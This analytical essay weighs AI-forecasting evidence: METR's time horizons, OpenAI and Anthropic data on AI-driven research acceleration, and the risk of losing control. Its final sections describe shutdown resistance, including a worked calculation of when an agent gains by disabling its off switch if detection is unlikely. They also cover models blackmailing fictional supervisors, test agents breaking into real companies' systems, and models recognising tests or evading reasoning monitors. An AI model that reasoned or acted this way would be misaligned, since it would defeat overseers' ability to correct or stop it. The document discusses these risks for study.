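The projected date depends far more on how fast the horizon grows than on the size of today's gap between METR's tasks and real work. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, METR's own tasks give a date of April 2028 at 50% success. Starting from OpenAI's real tasks moves that date by about a year and a half at the same pace. At 80% success, changing the pace alone moves the date by 16 years.

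Naam argues that the gap between test horizons and real-task horizons is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. The rough calculation from March supports his finding at 80%. At 50%, it gives a doubling time of five months, which is slower than METR's pace since 2024 but faster than the seven-month doubling time across METR's whole series. At that rate, the gap at 50% would double about every 13 months if test horizons double every 3.6 months, but would shrink if they double every seven.

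An 80% horizon could stagnate for a reason unrelated to task length. If about a fifth of requests fail because they are vague or the tools break, a better model will complete more long tasks but hardly improve on short ones, where most of the remaining failures have nothing to do with its ability. OpenAI's figures fit this pattern, since success rose sharply on tasks of several hours while the implied 80% horizon barely moved. If this explanation is right, clearer requests and more reliable tools could lengthen the 80% horizon quickly. But the published success rates would look the same if models often misjudged what people want, and better tools wouldn't fix that.

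Naam's case that the gap is growing therefore seems weaker than his case that it is large. Four months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, can't support a forecast for the 2040s. But the data are a good reason not to assume that real work follows METR's curve with a fixed delay, as forecasters with shorter timelines tend to do.

### Data that would settle it

OpenAI could remove the effect of delegation by testing its March model on a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in October, so that both models face the same work. Replaying old tasks is awkward because the surrounding code will have changed and some requests depend on experiments that have since finished. But a few hundred suitable tasks would be enough for a useful comparison.

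The company could also pay people to attempt a random sample of the tasks with only the instructions the agent received. This would replace estimated human times with measured ones and show how many of the tasks nobody can complete. Some of these people should be experts in the relevant code and others generally skilled programmers, so that the results could be converted into METR's units. Graders should not know whether a person or a model did the work, especially for writing and analysis, where mistakes are easy to miss.

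Similar data from other companies would help, especially from Anthropic, where METR found the clearest AI-driven speedup in progress. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and calls on the companies to compete on transparency.

The two views predict different results for a repeat of the March tasks and models. If real horizons grow as fast as METR's 3.6-month trend, OpenAI's 50% horizon should have doubled almost twice between March and October on identical tasks. The delegated tasks suggest 1.4 doublings at 50% success and about 0.4 at 80%. If a controlled comparison showed about two doublings at both levels, it would mean the gap is roughly constant and the changing mix of tasks had hidden some of the progress. If it still showed about 0.4 doublings at 80%, even after the impossible requests were removed, that would be strong evidence for Naam's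 view.

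## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

OpenAI's agents finish almost half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That could speed up AI research a great deal, or hardly at all if something other than researchers' time limits progress. Even a large speed-up would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. METR's November estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI's figure for itself suggest very different speed-ups so far.

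### A model of the feedback loop

Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of the total research effort so far yields *r* doublings of software quality. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that software twice as good lets the AI researchers do twice as much work in a month. To double quality, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), and after each doubling the researchers work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

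2^(1/*r*) / 2

times as long as the previous one. If *r* is 2, total effort has to grow by only 41% each time, so each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple, so each doubling takes twice as long. At exactly 1, the pace stays constant. The table follows five doublings, the first of which takes a year.

| Months needed for | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 2, scarce chips |
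|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 8.5 | 12 | 24 | 14.3 |
| Third doubling | 6 | 12 | 48 | 17 |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 | 12 | 96 | 20.2 |
| Fifth doubling | 3 | 12 | 192 | 24 |

At *r* = 2, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into 41 months, though real software would reach some limit first. At *r* = 0.5, the fifth doubling alone takes 16 years, so even fully automated research doesn't guarantee an explosion.

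The last column assumes a limited supply of chips, which the AI systems doing the research need both to run on and for their experiments. Doubling the work they could do then adds only 19% to useful effort, so progress slows down even though *r* is still 2. Progress would speed up only if the doubling added more than 41%. A company can buy more chips, but then part of the acceleration comes from its spending.

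METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) noted that some economic models predict many years of progress within months once AI agents automate AI research. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote a note for METR on a new paper that models whether the feedback between AI progress and AI research could become strong enough to sustain itself.

While people still do much of the research, AI can speed it up without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company's cumulative research effort doubled every year before AI helped, and AI then triples what its researchers get done. In the first year they add three units of effort instead of one, so the total rises from 1 to 4, which is two doublings instead of one. If AI's help stays threefold, the company manages only 1.3 doublings in the second year and 1.1 in the third, because a larger total takes more effort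 to double. To keep up two doublings a year, AI would have to multiply the researchers' effort by 6 in the second year and 12 in the third. One fast year could therefore come from a boost that is about to fade or from a feedback loop that is getting stronger.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Four METR researchers were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, headcounts and internal surveys, among other material, according to a METR description quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, which left out particularly sensitive topics.

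METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were "closer to 1.3x or 3x the historical rate". METR's wording presents this range as a judgement, although Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval. METR did calculate a 95% confidence interval for a narrower figure. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

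uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, says that most staff on the project accepted the doubling but that considerable disagreement remained. METR had thought any marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's use of computing power had been growing all along. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosted an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on the report, says a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The timing fits, since the faster pace began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write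 code on its own for hours.

The timing also counts slightly against METR's explanation. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. For AI to be the main cause now, its contribution must have grown as the other causes faded; otherwise, progress should have sped up further. This shift may well have happened, but the published scores cannot show it.

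According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So far it has mainly sped up people's work. One researcher told METR that Anthropic had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Rodriguez reports early signs of Claude doing major research by itself in several parts of the training process. By Anthropic's count, Claude did almost none of the company's research end to end in early 2026 and about a quarter in August, under human supervision.

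METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident about this, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. In terms of the model above, METR saw no sign that Anthropic was in the last column of the table, but it did not publish an estimate of *r*.

Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot follow most of the reasoning. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the missing items include estimates of how much training had accelerated, a breakdown of progress between computing power, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Readers would need that breakdown to check the 80% figure. METR says the redacted evidence made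 it take the doubling more seriously, but that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

### How much the test scores can support

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose objection Rodriguez describes, thinks the published scores may partly reflect a one-off jump in ability. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and large runs usually bring such a jump. After allowing for it, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

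Anthropic's earlier analysis gives Ord some support. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic placed the model about one point above the company's previous trend of 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same trend, or about five months ahead. A general speed-up in research should have lifted both models, while a jump in size would lift only Mythos, so the results fit Ord's explanation better.

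Anthropic's newer models matter more, because a one-off jump would not keep the trend line steep. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw scores for three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. They do make that argument harder to defend, though outsiders have to take their scores on trust.

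METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods, different tests and some models left out, and almost every version gave a rate of about double. This makes a statistical fluke less likely, but the index itself could still be misleading. AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, and the previous section's evidence suggests that harder-to-check work may be improving more slowly. The index could instead understate progress. METR points out that AI's scores on mathematics tests have hardly accelerated, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

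The size of Anthropic's speed-up also depends on the baseline. In Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The speed-up looks smaller against other developers' models than against Anthropic's own past, and METR suggests that Anthropic may simply have been catching up. That explanation becomes weaker once a company has the best models, because it then has nobody to copy. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

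Progress has also accelerated before for reasons that had little to do with automated research. Epoch AI, which publishes the index that Anthropic adapted, found that the best score across all developers began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, and the best fit used two straight lines, a steeper one for reasoning models and another for the rest. A new training method can therefore almost double the pace by itself. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it already includes most of that gain, and reasoning models alone cannot explain a second acceleration. Another new training method could explain it, and Anthropic would have good reason to redact such a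 method.

### Spending as an explanation

According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Imas and Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of it came from AI. Their finding need not contradict METR, which ruled out only a faster increase in training compute, because companies can also spend more on staff, data and chips for experiments.

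Anthropic had more to spend. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. He notes that revenue pays for more computing power, which leads to better models and more revenue. This is also a feedback loop, but it depends on customer spending and chip production, and it slows down when either of them does.

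The two explanations overlap, because a company has to pay for the AI that does its research. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the top tenth by usage each used at least $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year. An economist could count this money as extra spending, while METR could count the same agents as AI speeding up research. To separate the two, someone would have to work out what the company would have achieved by spending the money on people and experiments instead.

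### OpenAI's smaller change

OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index, according to its report of 18 November. Epoch's own estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports both figures. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher than Epoch's estimate, while METR found a 90% increase at Anthropic.

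The two percentages are based on different comparisons. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas OpenAI's figure compares one company with the best models from any company, over overlapping periods, which would hide part of any recent acceleration. OpenAI also warns that its models score higher on its version of the index than on the original. If that advantage is constant, it won't affect the rate, but if it has grown, the true increase is even smaller than 17%.

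In October, each OpenAI researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. If a shortage of labour were the main thing holding research back, we might expect this increase to have sped it up more. Some of the effect may not have appeared yet, because much of the research behind the models measured so far took place before October. A shortage of chips or good ideas could also explain why the effect hasn't been larger.

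Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes two limits that OpenAI expects: tasks that are hard to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time, and computing power will matter more as other obstacles shrink. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also made more computing power available, so agents may not have caused the increase. Agents also rarely did high-level planning.

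OpenAI's researchers also credit people with most of the important ideas. Those who worked on post-training and on safety monitoring said that people came up with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The pretraining researchers said the same of GPT-6 Astra but described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are a few people's recollections about two models released less than three months apart, so they show little about a trend, but they match METR's finding that AI was helping people more than replacing them.

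### Researchers' reports of their own productivity

Anthropic staff report much larger gains than the test scores show. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a twelvefold gain in individual productivity doesn't make a whole company 12 times as fast.

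People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with METR deciding at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. The tools they used are now far out of date, so the slowdown is little evidence about current agents. But the trial is still a reason to distrust people's impressions, and in May METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of a similar staff survey partly on these grounds.

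Other estimates rely less on impressions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the code was as good as before and no more verbose, and found that every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality seems the weak point, because agents can produce a lot of code nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

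*My picture of the present in AI*, posted before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times by the time of writing. The median answer from OpenAI's staff was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. If 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. This may be too high, since suddenly losing the agents would also disrupt a team that had organized its work around them.

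The simple model can be used to compare these estimates with measured progress. The next table assumes, as in the example above, that total research effort had been doubling every year, that AI's help then stayed constant for a year, and that chips were not a limit.

| How many times AI multiplies researchers' work | Rate of progress over the year, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 1.6 (outside estimate, early 2026) | 1.4 |
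| 1.7 (headcount that OpenAI's staff would trade) | 1.4 |
| 2 (Kwa's lower limit for Anthropic) | 1.6 |
| 4 (self-reported gain from Mythos) | 2.3 |
| 12 (Anthropic's Slack polls, October) | 3.7 |

A twelvefold gain lasting a year would have produced faster progress than even METR's highest figure of 3. Staff reported that gain only in October, so it can't have applied all year, but the mismatch also suggests that they overestimate their gains or that something else limits the company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions even the fourfold claim. Taken literally, the claim would mean that AI helps Anthropic's technical staff as much as being able to do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings as well as in programming. METR's figure of 1.9 would require AI to have multiplied effort by about 2.7, well above the cautious estimates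 and far below those in the polls.

### Anthropic's threshold and METR's independence

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters for Anthropic because the company has committed to stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Its August risk report said progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, so the statement was narrowly true.

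Anthropic's published estimates kept rising during the autumn. About six weeks before METR's report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. After the report, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

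If the threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, METR's central figures do not quite support this on their own. Those figures are a rate of 1.9 with 80% of the increase due to AI, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's wider range. Anthropic may have stronger evidence in the data it withheld, or it may have relied mainly on its expectations for the next models.

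Critics quoted by Mother Jones question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI don't pay METR for its assessments, but they have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic decides how much its assessors see and has promised six METR staff access similar to its employees'. METR now requires anyone who receives a job offer from a company to withdraw from work on that company, a rule that would have applied to one of the report's co-authors.

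The result could have suited Anthropic, because investors like fast progress and the company was preparing to sell shares. But it also undercut a three-month-old risk report and brought the company closer to having to meet expensive safety commitments. METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration. There is little sign that METR distorted its conclusions, but selective redaction can mislead readers even when the assessor is honest, because the company chooses which parts of the argument they see.

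McCandlish defends the redactions on safety as well as commercial grounds, arguing that competitors who learned how to make faster progress would increase the risks METR worries about. This is a reasonable argument against publishing methods, but a weaker one against publishing totals, such as the share of progress due to algorithms. Totals would help outsiders judge the claim without showing competitors how to speed up.

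### Results that could settle it

Anthropic could publish that division of progress along with yearly totals for staff, experiments and agent use. Outsiders could then estimate *r* by comparing the growth of total effort with the growth of software quality. They could measure software quality by how much less computing power a new model needs to match an old model's score. If the company won't publish the figures, it could show them to several assessors who don't depend on it for access. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the unredacted report. OpenAI favours a rule requiring every laboratory to report signs of self-improvement.

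A controlled trial would test the 80% figure more directly. A company could randomly assign some research teams to work for three months with a much smaller allowance of agents but the same number of chips, then compare what each group contributed to the next model. The trades that OpenAI's staff offered suggest this would be a large sacrifice, and the two groups might share results. But companies already run randomized tests on far less important questions.

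In August, Cunningham and Nate Rush looked beyond the companies' own tests to public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, checking for signs that language models had raised the rate of discovery. Algorithms are the most relevant to AI development because better ones can be used directly in the next model.

Even without a trial, another year of data will help show whether AI's contribution is still growing. In the example with a constant threefold boost, progress falls from twice the old rate to 1.3 times in the second year. If Anthropic's index is still rising at twice the old rate in October 2027, and chips, staff and experiments have not grown faster than before, AI's contribution must have increased with each generation of models. A rate nearer 1.3 times the old one would suggest that agents sped up research considerably in 2026 but that their contribution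 has since levelled off.

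## Whether more capable systems would escape human control

Luisa Rodriguez notes in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, there is less time to verify that each new model is safe before it helps build the next. That would be a serious problem if very capable systems tended to work against the people running them, and a smaller one if they stayed within the limits people set.

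### The argument from goals and power

The argument that more capable systems could be dangerous is older than today's models, and it doesn't depend on machines having feelings or ambitions. Here, a system's goal means whatever outcome its choices tend to bring about.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, because skill at planning helps a system reach a goal but doesn't determine what the goal is. A successful fraudster often understands his victims' interests very well and harms them anyway, which is a reason to doubt the objection that a very intelligent system would understand morality and therefore act on it. Bostrom's claim is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show that developers are likely to build a system with a harmful goal.

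The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had added another step in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for nearly any purpose, so systems with very different goals would have reasons to pursue all three. Take an agent whose only goal is to finish a task. It has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running and no chance if people shut it down, which they will do with a probability of 20%. If it leaves the off switch alone, its chance of finishing is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it tries to disable the switch, and people shut it down whenever they catch it trying, its chance is

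0.9 × (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the probability of being caught. Disabling the switch is the better plan whenever *q* is below 20%. At *q* = 50%, the agent does best by leaving the switch alone, just as a harmless agent would. If a later version is better at avoiding detection and *q* falls to 10%, the best plan changes even though the goal has not. Good behaviour under close supervision is therefore weak evidence about behaviour without it.

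The calculation leaves out any aversion the agent itself has to disobeying people. Developers could try to train such an aversion into it, but training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. To demonstrate this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end anyway, still jumping over obstacles skilfully. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the agent had not learned to distinguish them. Doing what people want and doing what they approve of are similarly hard to separate while people can check all the results.

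TVW mentions controlled simulations in which language models tried to deceive evaluators or to blackmail fictional supervisors who were going to shut them down. These simulations show that such behaviour can occur, but not how often it would in ordinary use. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, told TVW that superintelligence built with "our current methods and our current understanding" would go catastrophically wrong.

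Each step seems plausible, but together they don't make catastrophe certain. The weakest step is the assumption that a trained network will pursue one goal consistently across many situations. A system with inconsistent habits might do a lot of damage without carrying out a long plan to gain power.

### Objectives and limits that designers build in

LeCun rejects the idea that intelligence brings a desire for power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people's urge to dominate comes from their evolution as social animals, so a machine would have no such urge unless someone built it in. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines machines with human ambitions, but it doesn't address Omohundro's argument that an agent would resist shutdown only because it can't finish its task when it is off.

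LeCun's proposed design is a better answer. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he described a system that plans with a world model and chooses the plan with the lowest total cost. Designers would build some of the costs into the system, where learning could not change them. For example, a kitchen robot could have a very high cost for moving a knife quickly near a person. It would then choose a plan that avoided doing so, however much longer dinner took.

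But designers would have to define every important limit correctly, and the system would have to predict when a plan would break one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, suggested a way to need fewer explicit limits. They considered a machine that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. If *U* is the value of an action to the person, the machine can act at once and expect E[*U*], the average value of the action, or let the person decide and expect

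E[max(*U*, 0)]

because the person will stop the action when *U* is negative. The second value is never lower than the first. If an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8, acting at once is worth 1 on average and asking first is worth 5. Asking remains better as long as the person makes the wrong decision less than 44% of the time. A machine of this kind would have a reason to keep its off switch, though developers would still need to make it care about what people want, and the coin experiment shows how that can go wrong.

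Present language models use neither design. Developers train rules into them and add outside protections such as filters, monitoring and isolated computers, which work only if people switch them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The lapse risked misuse by people rather than escape by an AI, but a developer could just as easily leave off a control on its own agents. LeCun worries more about a few companies controlling AI because, he told TVW, AI "will mediate all of our information diet".

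### Intelligence, power and missing numbers

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply their distinction between intelligence and power to this danger. A brilliant system that can only recommend purchases to a manager has less power than a simple program that can spend the company's money. They would therefore limit what AI systems can do by giving each program only the permissions its job requires, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs, as is done with other dangerous technologies. They also expect companies to demand reliable work on small tasks before trusting a system with large ones, which would exclude any system that followed instructions absurdly literally.

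The trial period would catch a clumsy system, but it might not catch one that behaved well because people were watching. The limits on permissions are more convincing, because even a deceptive system can't use access it doesn't have and can't obtain. Their weak point is computer security, since an agent that can break into other systems can obtain access nobody gave it. Kapoor expects AI to give attackers a temporary advantage over defenders in the next few years, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's summary of a WIRED article.

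The same summary quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. She objects that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation. She thinks, for example, that using AI models in nuclear operations could cause catastrophic failures. Such failures would not require a model to be especially intelligent or to escape human control.

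Engineers can estimate a component's failure rate by running it many times. If it never fails in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Forecasters can't run trials of human extinction, so they split the event into steps and assign each a probability, which leaves a lot to judgement. With five steps, a 90% chance for each gives 59% overall, while a 50% chance for each gives 3%.

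Khlaaf's objection is strong against precise extinction estimates, including those researchers give in surveys, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A developer who calls the risk low has no failure rate to cite either, and for a risk of this size, whoever releases the system would normally have to supply the evidence.

### What test agents did in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 26 August, METR published a short investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

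Claude models also reached real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions, which is standard in such tests.

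Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It had missed some transcripts, and in August, while preparing material for METR, it found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported another incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not yet assessed as of September.

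These searches produced the kind of numbers Khlaaf asks for, but they are hard to interpret. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The larger collection includes a lot of work unrelated to hacking. A useful rate would count only occasions when a model could have reached a real system and had some reason to.

People who fear a loss of control can cite the Hugging Face attack as an example of Omohundro's argument. Access to another company's computers can help with a task as narrow as a test, so nobody had to give the agents a desire for power. Anthropic's slow discovery of its January incident also worries people who hold this view, because humans can't correct behaviour they haven't noticed.

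A sceptic can reply that the developers had asked the models to hack and then failed to contain them. Anthropic made this argument in a letter to Congress, writing that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from the letter. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

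The configuration error explains much of what happened in the Claude incidents. A model that treats its target as part of a simulation may attack a real company without intending to harm one. The incidents also expose a weakness in built-in limits like LeCun's, because a rule against attacking real systems won't stop a system that wrongly predicts that its target is simulated. The most important evidence is how the models responded to signs that the target was real.

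Agents also worked together in the Hugging Face attack, and a group of agents could be harder to supervise than a single model. But breaking into a company during a hacking test falls well short of the escape from human control that Scher fears, in which agents would keep running and gaining resources while people tried to stop them.

### How risky the present models are

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning harmful goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend, from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case for "low" into eight main claims. Three of them matter most here:

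| Anthropic's claim | What would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, the ability to cause harm without detection | Models that hide how capable they are |
| Severe misalignment that affects a model everywhere and that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | Models that behave well only when they recognize a test |
| If such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe | Models that learn to get round monitoring |

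The third claim is noticeably weaker than the others, so the low rating depends heavily on the first two. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of weakness in its list of limitations, which includes the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities or recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that dangerous tendencies could appear suddenly as models grow.

Outside assessors have mostly accepted Anthropic's conclusions while criticizing its evidence. In May, METR agreed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. METR also relied on its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated an important field.

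Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, METR questions the methodology but agrees that the risk is low.

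METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold of two years' progress in one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in the private version of its report than in the public one that the models had not crossed the threshold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under a factor of two, and the company conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

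METR's two conclusions are compatible because the threshold concerns the pace of research, while the risk rating concerns whether those particular models could cause a catastrophe. A model can greatly speed up research and still be too weak, or too well behaved, to take control of anything. An early-warning threshold is useful because a company can cross it before the danger arrives.

The November models don't clearly change these ratings. Anthropic still rates misalignment risk as low for Claude Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR tested an early version and thought the model probably couldn't fully automate Anthropic's research, but was not certain. But by Anthropic's account, the model has stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors, which weakens several parts of the August argument. Anthropic says its conclusion had more support than it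 needed.

OpenAI rates what a model could do, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, so its ratings can't be compared directly with Anthropic's "low". It classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" in computer security and "High" in biology and chemistry. Astra is also its first released model to reach "High" in AI self-improvement.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that the new Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. On most alignment evaluations it performed about as well as before. Mowshowitz considers this a sign that alignment is getting worse, because a model that recognizes tests can get the same score while behaving worse elsewhere. He may be too pessimistic about any single model, but the trend is bad because developers rely on both tests and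 monitoring to show that the risk is low.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published in February, is the broadest official assessment. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. According to Bengio and colleagues, the series is backed by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The 2026 edition appeared before the July attack and the autumn's models, so it describes the nature of the problem better than its current extent.

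### The risk from successors

The low ratings apply to particular models with particular safeguards. Scher's warning is about superintelligence, so he could accept all of these ratings without changing his mind. One of Anthropic's main reasons for calling the risk low is that the models can't yet do much harm in secret, and that reason weakens as models improve.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that the pace of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic also warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

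Anthropic assesses each new model mainly by asking what has changed since the last one. Mowshowitz fears that reviewers could dismiss each small change and so keep relying on an argument after it has stopped being true. If every release raised the risk by a third, no single release would look alarming, but eight would raise it tenfold. Reassessing the whole case at regular intervals would reduce this danger.

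People who fear a loss of control should be reassured if developers become good at finding hidden goals in AI models. To test this, a company could secretly train such goals into ten models, mix them with ten ordinary ones, and ask independent auditors to identify them. If auditors usually missed a quarter of hidden goals, they would have only about a 6% chance of finding all ten. Repeated successes would therefore be good evidence that auditors can find hidden goals, especially if the models were too capable for the auditors to fool easily. But goals that researchers plant may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident.

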